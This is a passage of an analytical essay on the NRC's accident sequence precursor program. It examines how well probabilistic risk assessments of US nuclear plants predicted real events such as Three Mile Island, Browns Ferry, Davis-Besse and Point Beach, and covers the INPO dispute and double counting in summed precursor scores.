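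The Rancho Seco event, on 20 March 1978, is a better candidate for a missing sequence. A dropped light bulb short-circuited the power supply to instruments that monitored the plant's feedwater and steam systems. The plant lost feedwater, and its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, boiled dry. When feedwater returned, it cooled the reactor too quickly. Rapid cooling under high pressure can crack the steel vessel that holds the core, a danger known as pressurized thermal shock. Minogue wrote that the incident arguably represented a new class of accident sequence that PRAs had not treated, and the NRC had started a research program to deal with it.

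The event's high score had little to do with that danger. The analysts had placed it in the loss-of-feedwater tree, so the 0.25 measured the chance that the core would overheat for lack of cooling. Their standard trees for this reactor type did not include survival of the vessel as a function. They noticed the event because it also involved a loss of feedwater, which the trees did cover. If a plant had cooled too quickly without first losing its feedwater, the same trees might have given the event a low score.

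At Three Mile Island, on 28 March 1979, the operators cut back the emergency injection that was replacing the water lost through the stuck relief valve. People had argued at length about whether the Reactor Safety Study had predicted this accident. Minogue answered that a PRA could readily predict the sequence of lost functions but did not model well how the accident unfolded, because that depended on an operator error of commission.

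A similar event had occurred 18 months earlier, in September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant. A control system fault reduced the feedwater supply, and a relief valve opened and closed nine times before sticking open. The operators cut back emergency injection there too, but the core survived. An NRC reviewer told the ACRS subcommittee that the precursor study had given this event a low probability despite its similarity to Three Mile Island. Minarick replied that the LER had too little information about the reduced injection.

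The Davis-Besse event was on the list of 52, but well down it. Another forerunner of the Three Mile Island accident was near the bottom. On 29 March 1978, a day after the Three Mile Island reactor first started up, one of its relief valves had stuck open. Although the analysts did this work after the accident, when everyone knew what to look for, they still couldn't recognize how dangerous the Davis-Besse event was, because the LER left out what the operators had done.

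### What the events showed about missing sequences

Minogue concluded that PRAs could have predicted most of the accident sequences, though not every component failure within them. In particular, he said that PRAs could not yet model common-cause failures, subtle interactions between systems, or the operators' mistaken actions.

The backup feedwater failures fit this description. Clogged suction strainers disabled the pumps at Point Beach in 1974 and at Kewaunee in 1975. At Turkey Point 3 in 1974, all three pumps failed to start in a test, mainly because workers had overtightened the packing around the pump shafts. An event tree with a branch for "backup feedwater fails" includes all of these events, but it does not show that a dirty strainer or one crew's maintenance habits could stop every pump at once.

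The eight largest events of 1980 and 1981 also belonged to classes PRAs had already identified, although some involved unusual failures and interactions. They included a loss of both heat exchangers at Brunswick 1 and a loss of cooling to the seals of the main coolant pumps at St. Lucie. Minogue called his reading of these two years a "quick look", and peer reviewers had not yet examined the work.

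The verdict depends partly on how broadly the analysts drew the classes. With four initiating events and a handful of functions, almost any disturbance at a plant will fit one of them. Basin and colleagues report that only a few of the precursors needed their own trees. After an accident, analysts can also classify it correctly even if they could not have predicted it. Reviewers at Britain's Systems Reliability Service pointed out that broad trees can accommodate odd events, such as an operator switching off a working safety system, more easily than a detailed model of one plant can. But because broad trees are so flexible, an event's fit in one is poor evidence that a detailed PRA contains it.

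A better test is to look for each event in the PRA of the plant where it happened. Basin and colleagues give the example of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, which lost feedwater in May 1979 in an event that the precursor analysts scored at about 0.016, eighth on their list. The analysts easily placed the event in their generic loss-of-feedwater tree, but the plant's own PRA, which was then unpublished, did not include it. After the event, the plant changed its procedures to forbid operators from shutting the valves in all its recirculation loops at once, and it marked the switches more clearly. Few plants had PRAs at the time, so the program could not have repeated this check for most of its 169 precursors.

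The events also gave a rough test of which sequences matter most. Excluding the three largest events, the analysts attributed about 60 per cent of the potential core damage at pressurized-water reactors to losses of feedwater, 30 per cent to losses of grid power and only 5 per cent to coolant leaks, whereas PRAs of these reactors generally gave leaks a large share. In the 1980–81 data, however, the feedwater share fell to zero and the grid-loss share rose to 70 per cent. Those two years had only eight events above 10⁻³, so the ranking could have changed because of when a few events happened to occur.

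An event could also be worth studying without a high score. In June 1980, a reactor at Browns Ferry failed to shut down fully when the operators triggered the scram system. The analysts gave the event a score of about 3 × 10⁻⁴, too low for the list of dominant sequences, mainly because the last successful scram had been fairly recent, so the fault could not have existed for long. Minogue still considered the event important for what it showed about the reliability of scram systems.

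### The disputed frequency

Minarick and Kukielka estimated the frequency of severe core damage by dividing the sum of the precursors' scores by the 432 reactor-years. They counted only events in which an initiating event had occurred, and they adjusted for losses of main feedwater, which operators did not have to report. The result was 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. They knew that the method could count the same risk more than once, so they made an approximate allowance for this, which brought the lower end of their range to 1.7 × 10⁻³. After peer review, the contractors revised the range to between 1.3 and 3.5 × 10⁻³.

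The PRAs published by early 1983 averaged about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, so the revised estimate was 4 to 12 times higher. Dividing one accident by 432 reactor-years also gives a high figure, 2.3 × 10⁻³. But a single accident is weak evidence, because even if the PRA average had been correct, there would have been about a 12 per cent chance of at least one accident in that time.

The NRC's research office argued that the two results were "not inconsistent" if one left out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco. Removing these three events lowers the sum of the scores by 1.64 and the frequency by 3.8 × 10⁻³, to about 7 × 10⁻⁴, which is within a factor of about two of the PRA average. The office justified the removal by assuming that plants had fixed the problems behind the events.

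That assumption is reasonable for forecasting the next decade, but it makes for a weak test of the PRAs. The three events made up more than four-fifths of the estimated frequency, and they had most clearly exposed the models' failings. If analysts drop every large event once the plants have responded to it, the remaining record will always look reassuring. It also wasn't clear that the fixes had worked everywhere. In February 1980, Crystal River 3 in Florida lost power to the same kind of instruments that had failed at Rancho Seco, and that event was among the eight largest of 1980 and 1981.

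An average over all plants was also hard to interpret. The NRC's office for analyzing operating data pointed out that a few poor plants could dominate it, making it a better description of those plants than of a typical one. The standard trees also introduced errors. The company that ran La Crosse complained that the analysts had misunderstood its cooling systems. Oak Ridge agreed and cut one event's score by a factor of about 150, from 1.8 × 10⁻² to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

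### INPO's claim of a thirtyfold overestimate

The most detailed criticism came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the nuclear industry set up after Three Mile Island. In September 1982 INPO reassessed the significant precursors and concluded that the study had overestimated the frequency of severe core damage by a factor of 30. Its reviewers argued that the analysts had ignored equipment that could have helped, counted some failures that did not matter, and given operators too little credit for improvising. The reviewers also took account of improvements that plants made after the accidents.

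The two assessments of Browns Ferry show where the difference came from. They used much the same event tree, according to Basin and colleagues, but put different numbers on its branches:

| Function | Chance of failure, precursor study | Chance of failure, INPO |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure injection | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure injection | 0.1 | 0.01 |

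In this tree, core damage follows if high-pressure injection fails and the operators then either cannot lower the pressure or cannot inject water at low pressure. INPO's figures give

0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻³.

The precursor study's figures give 1.0 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1) ≈ 0.33. An allowance for the failure of long-term cooling, which INPO left out, raises this to 0.39. The two scores differ by a factor of more than 100.

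INPO had a good argument about high-pressure injection. A small pump that normally serves the control rods ran throughout the fire and delivered about 100 gallons a minute. Opening one valve on a test line would have raised its output to about 225 gallons a minute. About 218, starting 40 minutes after shutdown, would have kept the core covered without other systems. The precursor analysts had given no credit for this, although the water was available and the step was simple.

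But the operators never opened the valve. They may not have thought of it, or they may not have needed it, since for much of the day they could lower the pressure and use other pumps. The record of the fire doesn't show how likely they would have been to find the valve if everything else had failed. An estimate of a 95 per cent chance of success is therefore as much a judgment as an estimate of zero. Basin and colleagues concluded that much of the gap came from systematic differences in the two groups' outlooks. INPO's scores were lower for all but one of the significant events it reassessed.

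The NRC replied that the factor of 30 did not apply to the estimated frequency. INPO had apparently left Three Mile Island out and compared the sums of the scores for the remaining significant events. That comparison included events in which nothing had started an accident sequence, which do not belong in the frequency calculation. In a like-for-like comparison, the study's frequency was four to seven times INPO's. The contributions per reactor-year were roughly these:

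| Source of the estimated frequency | Precursor study | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Browns Ferry | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rancho Seco | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Everything else | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

INPO got its lower figure for Three Mile Island by averaging the accident over about 1,500 reactor-years of operation, including reactors outside the United States and experience into 1982. The NRC objected that INPO had not searched the additional reactor-years for more precursors. Including them without adding any precursors lowered the rate. INPO also left out failures of the scram system and treated the study as a forecast, though it was presented as an estimate of past risk.

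The dispute ended without an agreed figure. The ACRS wrote in a May 1983 letter that the precursor study, like PRA generally, relied considerably on judgment, and that large differences would probably remain even if both groups used the same detailed event trees.

A preliminary estimate for 1980 and 1981 was much lower, at about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The fall was due partly to plant experience, including slightly better performance by some safety systems, and partly to analysts now giving partial credit for "feed and bleed", a way of cooling the core by pumping water in and letting it escape through a relief valve. The NRC thought that the risk had probably fallen but would not say by how much. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, the final report on those two years, also describes an apparent decrease in most of the failure probabilities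 and initiating event frequencies, though not all of it was statistically significant.

### How adding up precursors counts the same risk twice

Part of the study's excess over the PRAs came from the arithmetic of adding up scores. The simplest case is a sequence with two parts: a loss of grid power, which happens 0.03 times a year, and the failure of a single backup system, which has a probability of 10⁻³. Core damage occurs when the two coincide, so the true frequency is

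0.03 × 10⁻³ = 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

Suppose now that a group of plants runs for 1,000 reactor-years. They lose the grid about 30 times, and the backup almost certainly works every time. Each loss scores a CCDP of 10⁻³, so together they contribute 0.03. If the backup's failure probability reflects the time it spends out of order, it is also unavailable for a thousandth of the period, or one reactor-year in all. Each of those outages is a degraded condition, with a ΔCDP of 0.03 times its length in years. Together the outages contribute another 0.03. The analyst adds the two contributions and gets

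(0.03 + 0.03) / 1,000 = 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year,

which is twice the true figure. Either half of the sequence is enough to estimate its whole risk, and the analyst has used both.

Minarick and Kukielka avoided this form of double counting by leaving degraded conditions out of the frequency, but another form remained. When the grid fails and the backup works, the event scores 10⁻³. When the backup fails too, the core melts and the event scores 1. The average score for a loss of the grid is therefore

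0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.002,

although the probability of core damage is only 0.001. The analyst has counted the accidents that happen and then added a probability of failure for the occasions on which the backup worked. With two independent backups the average score is about four times too high, and with three it is about eight times too high.

Minarick described this problem to the ACRS subcommittee. Initial work suggested it could have inflated the study's frequency by a factor of three if the failures that occurred together were really independent. The NRC's reactor regulation office thought the factor could be considerably larger.

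As a correction, that office proposed that the analyst divide each sequence, before looking at the events, into one part to observe and the rest to calculate. In the example, the loss of the grid could be observed and the failure of the backup calculated. Every loss of the grid would then score 10⁻³, whatever the backup did, and the sum would come to 3 × 10⁻⁵. For the same reason, the office objected to giving the Three Mile Island accident a score of 1, because that biased the estimate upward. Under this method, a real accident gets a probability below 1 because the failures that completed it enter the calculation through the failure probabilities.

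The difficulty is that analysts have to choose the division in advance, because choosing it after seeing which failures occurred would let them bias the result in either direction. Many serious events also begin with something that nobody would have listed as a separate part of a sequence. Oak Ridge agreed to evaluate the method. The ACRS noted in its letter that reviewers had suggested several ways of analyzing the data but that none seemed to be unequivocally "the right one".

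A more conventional alternative is to count initiating events and system failures separately, turn each count into a rate, and put the rates into an ordinary event tree. For pressurized-water reactors, this gave 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ with the study's failure probabilities and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ with INPO's. This method avoids the double counting but loses the information about which failures happened together. The Browns Ferry fire, for example, would be counted as one failure of each of several systems, with no record that a single fire had caused them all. The method is therefore a poor choice for anyone who suspects that the models leave out common causes.

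### Why matching totals say little about completeness

The NRC later calculated an annual ASP index by adding up the scores of a year's precursors and dividing by the reactor-years. It compared this index with the average CDF from the individual plant examinations (IPEs), the risk studies operators made of their own plants, mostly in the early 1990s. That average was about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The index includes both initiating events and degraded conditions, so it can double count, as shown above. It also leaves out events that score below the program's threshold, which lowers it. An index close to the IPE average could therefore result from these two errors canceling out.

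Even an index free of both errors would say little about missing sequences. For a given initiating event, a risk model calculates

CDF = assumed frequency × conditional probability of core damage.

The contribution to the index is

observed frequency × conditional probability of core damage.

If the conditional probability comes from the same model, or a similar one, it cancels when the analyst compares the two results. The comparison then tests only whether the initiating event happened as often as the model assumed. Suppose the model gives a conditional probability of 10⁻³ when the true value is 2 × 10⁻³, because it omits a common-cause failure. With 0.03 initiating events a year, the model and the index both give 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year, but the true frequency is 6 × 10⁻⁵. Scoring degraded conditions doesn't solve the problem, because those scores also depend on the model's list of what else could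 go wrong.

The 1982 study used its own event trees, which made it somewhat more independent of the models it might have checked than the later SPAR models were. Reyes told the NRC's commissioners in 2004 that when NRC staff compared SPAR models with the operators' own PRAs, the SPAR models captured 80 to 85 per cent of the operators' core damage frequency. That comparison is a useful check on how faithfully the simpler models reproduce the detailed ones, but it also means that the two kinds of model probably share many of their omissions.

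A missing sequence can raise the index if its early stages occur at a plant and the analyst adds it to the model, but the effect will usually be too small to notice. With about 100 reactors operating, a precursor that scores 10⁻⁴ adds 10⁻⁶ to that year's index, less than 2 per cent of the IPE average. The number of precursors varies by more than that from year to year. To find out whether a plant's PRA omitted the sequence, someone has to look for the event in that PRA, as SAI's reviewers did for Oyster Creek.

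## Precursors that the plant's own model did not contain

NRC staff eventually checked each precursor from fiscal years 1994 to 2002 against the PRA or IPE of the plant where it had happened. Reyes told the commissioners in 2004 that about 20 per cent involved an initiating event or a failure mode that the plant's model did not explicitly contain. The report calls these unmodeled precursors. The check was a harder test than fitting events into the broad standard trees of 1982, because the staff used detailed models of individual plants, and it is the program's most direct measurement of what the plants' models leave out.

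### What the 20 per cent counts

Reyes lists the unmodeled precursors in a table with 16 entries but does not give the total number of precursors that the staff checked. The following year's status paper has enough figures to work it out. In 2005 Reyes put the share for fiscal years 1993 to 2004 at about 26 per cent. Elsewhere in the same paper he divides the calculated risk among groups of 4, 3 and 156 precursors, which makes 163. His new list of unmodeled precursors has 23 entries, and 23 out of 163 would be only 14 per cent. But many entries cover more than one reactor. Counting each reactor separately gives 43, and

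43 / 163 ≈ 26 per cent.

The staff therefore counted by reactor, which turns the 16 entries in the 2004 comparison into 26 precursors. Of the 163 precursors, 22 came from fiscal year 2003 and 16 from fiscal year 2004, leaving about 125 for 1993–2002. The 26 precursors are 21 per cent of those 125. The actual denominator was slightly smaller, because the 2004 comparison started a year later.

Counting by reactor makes sense for adding up risk, since a design fault at a three-reactor plant threatens three cores, but it is less suitable for counting omissions. The Oconee plant in South Carolina has three reactors and three entries on the list, so it accounts for nine of the 26 unmodeled precursors. D.C. Cook in Michigan accounts for three more, which means nearly half the total comes from two sites. The 16 entries are a better count of separate omissions, because finding the same fault at three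 sister reactors is one discovery. With about 100 reactors running for nine years, 16 entries is roughly one for every 60 reactor-years.

### What the models lacked

The list can be sorted by what the plant's model was missing, though a few entries fit in more than one row. The years are those the NRC gives, and some are fiscal years, which begin the previous October.

| What the plant's model lacked | Entries | Precursors, by reactor | Plants |
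|---|---|---|---|
| A pipe break or fire that damages other equipment | 5 | 10 | D.C. Cook (1998, 1999), Oconee (1999, 2000), Kewaunee (2001) |
| A design or component fault that could disable several machines | 4 | 6 | Haddam Neck (1996), Prairie Island (2000), Columbia (2002), Point Beach (2002) |
| Debris or ice in the water supply | 4 | 5 | LaSalle (1996), Wolf Creek (1996), Callaway (2002), Harris (2002) |
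| A procedure that could not have worked | 1 | 3 | Oconee (1998) |
| Corroding metal | 1 | 1 | Davis-Besse (2002) |
| A mistake during shutdown | 1 | 1 | Wolf Creek (1994) |

Most of the pipe-break entries concern high-energy lines, which carry steam or hot water under pressure. At D.C. Cook, a break in such a line at any of several places would have damaged safety equipment. The analysts scored this at 4 × 10⁻⁴ for each of the plant's two reactors. An entry from the year before concerns a line in the turbine building whose failure could have disabled every component cooling water pump at Cook 2, which would have affected the cooling of other safety equipment. At Oconee, a break could have disabled the switchgear that feeds power to safety equipment. Oconee also had a 16-inch fire main that ran through a building full of pumps and was not designed to survive an earthquake. If it had broken,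 the water could have flooded the pumps for emergency injection and component cooling.

A PRA can include pipe breaks and pump failures and still miss these events. Fault trees group equipment by function, and the fact that a steam pipe runs past a row of pumps appears nowhere in them unless an analyst has walked the building or studied the drawings. Suppose, with invented figures, that a steam pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and that two pumps, failing independently, are both out of action one time in 2,500. The model puts the frequency of a break with both pumps lost at

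1/10,000 × 1/2,500 = 4 × 10⁻⁸ per year.

If the steam always disables both pumps, the true figure is 10⁻⁴ per year, 2,500 times higher. The model already included the pipe and both pumps, and lacked only the connection between them.

The debris entries also involve machines connected by their water supply. At Callaway, in Missouri, a floating bladder inside a water tank was falling apart, and the pieces could have stopped all the backup feedwater pumps that drew on the tank. At LaSalle, in Illinois, concrete sealant injected into a water tunnel fouled the cooling systems of both reactors. Wolf Creek, in Kansas, lost one train of emergency cooling water in 1996 when frazil ice, fine crystals that form in very cold moving water, built up on the intake screens. The reactor had tripped, and the steam-driven feedwater pump was also unavailable.

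Oconee's 1998 entry concerns the operators' instructions. After a large coolant leak, emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank. When the tank runs low, the operators must switch the pumps to the sump, a pit at the bottom of the containment building where the leaked water collects. Oconee's emergency procedure set conditions for this switch, but because the tank's level instruments were miscalibrated, those conditions would never have been met and the operators would have had to improvise. A PRA normally includes a small probability that operators fail to make the switch, but analysts estimate that probability assuming that the instructions work.

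At least ten of the 16 entries describe what a fault could have done, using words such as "potential" or "postulated". People mostly found these omissions by inspecting equipment or rechecking designs, before any accident sequence had begun.

The program's founders had expected PRAs to be weak on common-cause failures and errors of commission. They were right about common-cause failures, which appear in most entries on the list. Errors of commission by control room staff are much rarer. Designers, engineers and maintenance workers made the mistakes behind most entries, often decades earlier. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (Reyes, 2006) reports a similar pattern in a later review of human error in the precursors of fiscal years 2000 to 2004. Of those precursors, 33 per cent involved a design deficiency and 28 per cent an inadequate engineering evaluation, while 14 per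 cent involved a wrong action or failure to act by operators.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

Control rods enter a pressurized-water reactor through nozzles in the vessel head, the heavy steel lid. In February 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that some of these nozzles had cracked and that the head had corroded. The coolant contains boric acid, which attacks ordinary steel when it leaks out and dries. If the head had given way, coolant would have escaped and the emergency pumps would have had to replace it.

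In September of that year, the plant also found that unqualified paint and other debris could have clogged the sump. In October it found a design fault that could have impaired the high-pressure injection pumps while they drew water from the sump. The plant had therefore been running with a growing chance of a coolant leak and with defects in the equipment needed to respond to one.

The combination matters much more than any one of the faults. Suppose the head had a 2 per cent chance of failing during the year, and that with the defects the emergency cooling would have failed 30 per cent of the time. The added risk is

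0.02 × 0.3 = 6 × 10⁻³.

If the sump and pumps had been sound, failing only 1 per cent of the time, the same leak would have added 2 × 10⁻⁴. The two inputs here are invented, but the NRC's analysts did reach a score of 6 × 10⁻³.

The NRC staff took three years to reach the score of 6 × 10⁻³. PRAs include coolant leaks, with frequencies estimated from experience or from studies of pipes, but no such figure applied to a half-corroded lid. Travers (2003), in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP)*, told the commissioners that the NRC's research office had started a project to estimate the chance of a leak from laboratory tests of the damaged steel, and that the timing of the analysis depended on when the plant's operator finished the tests. The staff sent out a preliminary analysis in September 2004 and the final one in March 2005. The most important input to the score came from that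 research project, although the result looks like the scores that analysts get by changing one entry in an existing model.

### Point Beach, 2001

In 1974, clogged strainers disabled backup feedwater pumps at the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin. In November 2001, the plant reported another way that all of these pumps could fail.

A pump that runs with its outlet blocked overheats and destroys itself. To prevent this, each backup feedwater pump had a recirculation line that returned some water whenever the main flow was low. Instrument air, the compressed air supply that works many of the plant's valves, held the valve on this line open. If the plant lost that air, the recirculation valves would close. After a trip, operators may need to cut back the flow to the steam generators to avoid cooling the reactor too fast. If they had done so with the recirculation valves closed, the pumps would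 have had no outlet for their water, and all of them could have failed permanently.

The last resort after a loss of feedwater is feed and bleed, and at Point Beach the relief valves used for it needed instrument air, as did the backup feedwater. A single loss of instrument air could therefore have disabled both. An analyst who treated the two failures as independent would have multiplied their probabilities and underestimated the chance of losing both.

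The fault had existed since the plant was built about 30 years earlier. The preliminary score was 7 × 10⁻⁴ for each reactor. This was one of the first analyses for which the program calculated an uncertainty range, which Travers gives as 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻³ with 90 per cent confidence. The upper end reaches the threshold for a significant precursor, but the program classifies events by the mean, and neither reactor's mean score met the threshold. The final scores were 6 × 10⁻⁴ for one reactor and 7 × 10⁻⁴ for the other.

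Less than a year later, Point Beach found another fault in the same recirculation lines. Each line contained a flow-restricting orifice, a plate with small openings. If the pumps had needed to switch from their normal tank to the plant's service water, which is dirtier, debris could have plugged the orifices and, as with the earlier fault, destroyed all the pumps. The analysts scored this at 4 × 10⁻⁴ for one reactor and 6 × 10⁻⁵ for the other. The 2005 list of unmodeled precursors does not include it, even though Reyes describes its effect in almost the same words as that of the air valves. The plant may have revised its model in the meantime, or the staff may have applied a different standard. The list gives no criteria for what counts as "explicitly modeled", so its totals depend on such judgments.

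### Wolf Creek, 1994

On 17 September 1994 the Wolf Creek reactor was shut down, and its residual heat removal system was removing the heat the fuel still produced. Operators carried out two activities that the plant's rules did not allow at the same time. This opened a path from the reactor's cooling system to the refueling water storage tank, and 9,200 gallons (about 35,000 liters) of coolant drained into it. The operators understood at once what had happened and closed a valve to stop the flow. The coolant warmed by only 4 °C, and no equipment had broken.

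The analysts nevertheless calculated a CCDP of 3 × 10⁻³, higher than for the grid loss at Catawba. The emergency pumps draw their water from the storage tank, and the coolant was flowing toward that tank through the same pipes the pumps would have needed to put it back. The event was dangerous mainly because the operators had little time to act and might have misread it.

Plant risk studies of that period dealt mostly with reactors running at power, when the initiating events are trips, pipe breaks and grid losses. A shutdown reactor produces less heat, but workers have equipment apart for maintenance and connect systems in ways they never would at power. The plant's model did not cover shutdown, so it could not include the Wolf Creek event. This kind of gap was easy to know about in advance, but filling it took a long time. Ten years after the event, the NRC had interim shutdown models for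 only ten plants.

Of the three cases, only Wolf Creek added a new kind of initiating event. Coolant leaks and losses of instrument air were already familiar, but the Davis-Besse model lacked a cause and the Point Beach model lacked a dependency. On a strict reading of Minogue's distinction between accident sequences and specific component failures, perhaps six of the 16 entries are missing sequences: the five for pipe breaks and fires, and the one for the Wolf Creek drainage. These six account for 11 of the 26 precursors, or about 9 per cent of all precursors in the period. But that reading would leave out Davis-Besse and Point Beach, which scored 6 × 10⁻³ and 7 × 10⁻⁴.

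### Why the percentage rose

Travers's status paper of 2003 lists a partial check on PRAs among the program's objectives but reports no share of unmodeled precursors. The reported share was 20 per cent in 2004 and 26 per cent in 2005. In 2006 Reyes reported 36 per cent, for fiscal years 1996 to 2005. Most of this rise has explanations other than models rapidly getting worse at describing the plants.

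The increase from 20 to 26 per cent came from one decision about cracked nozzles. After Davis-Besse, the staff counted nozzle cracking at ten other reactors as precursors. In 2004 they had already included most of these cases in the total number of precursors but had not listed them as unmodeled. In 2005 they did list them. Without the ten cracking cases, the 2005 list has 33 precursors, and

33 / 163 ≈ 20 per cent,

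exactly the share of the year before.

The next increase came mainly from a change in the years covered. The 2006 paper implies a total of 137 precursors for 1996–2005, of which 15 belong to fiscal 2005. That leaves 122 for 1996–2004. Since the total for 1993–2004 had been 163, the three years that dropped out held about 41 precursors. Only one of those 41, Wolf Creek's drainage of 1994, is on the list of unmodeled precursors. Taking those years away from the 2005 figures gives

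(43 − 1) / (163 − 41) ≈ 34 per cent.

New events in 2005 and revisions to earlier ones must account for the last two points. The revisions went in both directions. For example, the 2005 list includes two Dresden reactors based on preliminary scores, but they are no longer among that year's precursors in the 2006 paper.

Until fiscal 2000, the program screened out many fires, floods and pipe breaks, and it set some other events aside as impractical to analyze. Plants' models were most likely to lack these kinds of event, so it is very unlikely that the models were nearly complete from 1993 to 1995 and then missed a third of what happened. The share of unmodeled precursors depends on which events the program analyzes as well as on how complete the models are, and a low share can result from a narrow search.

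The series cannot be extended to the present because, by 2024, the annual report no longer gave the share of unmodeled precursors and its list of precursors did not show which ones were in the plant's model.

### Later cases

The events added in 2005 resemble the earlier ones. At all three reactors at Palo Verde, in Arizona, a section of pipe between the sump and the emergency pumps had held air instead of water for at least 11 years. The pumps could have drawn in the air and stopped working when operators switched them to the sump. The analysts scored this at 4 × 10⁻⁵ for each reactor. At the Harris plant in North Carolina, a fire could have caused certain valves to move without a command, disabling a pump that supplied coolant and cooled the main pumps' seals.

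In January 2004 Calvert Cliffs 2, in Maryland, tripped after losing main feedwater, and a failed relay then made the reactor cool too quickly. The final score was low, at 2 × 10⁻⁶, but the NRC listed the event as one that the plant's own model did not explicitly contain, even though overcooling after a loss of feedwater had been the novel feature of the Rancho Seco event in 1978.

In a later example, in January 2012, an insulator broke at the Byron plant in Illinois and disconnected one of the three conductors, or phases, that supplied grid power to the second reactor. The reactor tripped. The relays that should have detected a loss of power did not respond to the loss of a single phase, so the safety equipment stayed connected to the faulty supply and its motors shut off automatically. The diesels could not take over until operators disconnected the supply by hand, about eight minutes later.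 The event trees described so far treat grid power as either present or lost, and if it is lost, the diesels either start or fail. At Byron the supply was only partly lost, and the diesels had not failed. To include such an event in these trees, an analyst has to add a third state of the grid supply and estimate how likely operators are to recognize it.

The program's staff regularly extend models in this way. Reyes noted in 2004 that they had historically encountered about two complex cases a year, including first-of-a-kind events that needed new models or methods. The program identified about a dozen precursors a year over the period covered by the 20 per cent finding.

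### The 2024 statement

The NRC says its 2024 review identified no new component failure modes or mechanisms, but this does not show that precursors missing from a plant's own model have stopped occurring. The statement covers only component failures that are new, apparently to the industry as a whole. In 2004, the staff had asked the broader question of whether an initiating event or failure mode was missing from the model of the plant where it occurred.

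Most of the 16 entries on the 2004 list would pass the 2024 test because they involved no new component failure mode. Engineers had long known that steam pipes break, that wet switchgear fails and that pumps overheat when their outlets are blocked. No component failed at Wolf Creek in 1994. There could therefore be no new component failure modes in a year when every plant's model turned out to lack something important.

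The statement also rests on little evidence. The program had only ten precursors in 2024. Most came from inspection findings, and most involved diesel generators or their supporting equipment, which every PRA contains. Even if the staff had checked all ten against the plants' own models and found every one of them there, the result would have been weak. If one precursor in five is still unmodeled, and the ten are independent, the chance of seeing none in a given year is

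0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent.

That chance would fall below 5 per cent after about 14 precursors in a row that were all in the plants' models. At the current rate, the program could collect 14 precursors in a year and a half, if its analysts recorded whether the plant's model contained each one.

### Four in five, or one in five

The 2004 finding can be summarized favorably or unfavorably. Reyes gave the favorable summary first, that most precursors were consistent with combinations of failures that the PRAs and IPEs had identified. This is a success for the models. Analysts had built them largely from drawings and failure statistics, and about 80 per cent of the serious events of the following years fitted them.

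Some of that success was easy, though, because the same kinds of precursor recur. Of the precursors in fiscal years 1993 to 2004 that began with an initiating event, 63 per cent were losses of grid power, and a single blackout in the northeastern United States in August 2003 produced eight of them. Every plant's PRA has an event tree for a loss of grid power, so the program counts that blackout as eight precursors that fit the models, although it is only one piece of evidence that the models include grid losses.

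Some two decades after the first PRA, one precursor in five did not fit the plant's model. Many of the unmodeled faults, however, were places where the plant differed from its own design documents or safety analyses. In the 2004 data, more than half of the precursors that Reyes sorted by cause involved such design-basis issues. A PRA describes the plant as documented, so the Oconee model could hardly have included a miscalibrated instrument that nobody knew about. But it could have included the general likelihood that a plant contains undiscovered faults affecting several systems, and the list of precursors is evidence of how often plants have such faults.

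Counting precursors also understates what was missing from the models, because several of the most serious precursors were unmodeled. In 2005 Reyes calculated an integrated index, which counts the risk from a long-lasting fault in every year the fault existed, not only the year it was discovered. Four unmodeled precursors, the air valves at the two Point Beach reactors and the pipe breaks at the two Cook reactors, made up 47 per cent of the total for 1993–2004. Another 27 per cent came from three significant precursors, Davis-Besse, Wolf Creek and Catawba. The first two were also unmodeled and, going by their scores, account for about 22 of the 27 points. So unmodeled precursors were about a quarter of the count but more than two-thirds of the calculated risk.

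The Lewis group had called an omission significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more, and these figures allow a rough test against that standard. The contributions over the 12 years were as follows:

| Unmodeled precursor | Score per year | Years counted | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Beach, two reactors | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻² |
| D.C. Cook, two reactors | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 7 | 5.6 × 10⁻³ |
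| Davis-Besse | 6 × 10⁻³ | 1 | 6 × 10⁻³ |
| Wolf Creek | 3 × 10⁻³ | 1 | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| Total | | | 2.8 × 10⁻² |

About 103 reactors ran during those years, for some 1,240 reactor-years. Dividing the summed precursor scores by that figure gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, a little over a third of the average CDF in the IPEs. For the industry as a whole, then, the omissions that were found did not double the risk. The estimate is rough because adding up precursor scores can overstate the risk by counting some of it twice, and understates it by leaving out every fault that nobody found.

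At two individual plants, a single omission added more risk than any American plant had calculated as its total. The highest CDF in any IPE was 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The air valves alone added 6 to 7 × 10⁻⁴ per year at Point Beach, and the pipe breaks added 4 × 10⁻⁴ per year at Cook. A regulator who used those plants' models to decide which equipment needed the most attention would have relied on a total that was too low by a factor of at least two, and the largest contributor would have been missing.

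In all three papers, Reyes cautioned that the occurrence of these precursors does not imply that they need to be modeled explicitly, although they might offer insights for future revisions of the PRA. He gave no reasons, but there are some good ones. Several of the omitted precursors had very low scores. The Prairie Island fault, in the water supply that lubricated the bearings of the plant's cooling pumps, scored only 1 × 10⁻⁶. A PRA may also cover a fault without naming it, since the probability it assigns to a common-cause failure of all the feedwater pumps is meant to include every cause, known or not. And once a plant has replaced a bad valve, a model that still includes the old valve is out of date.

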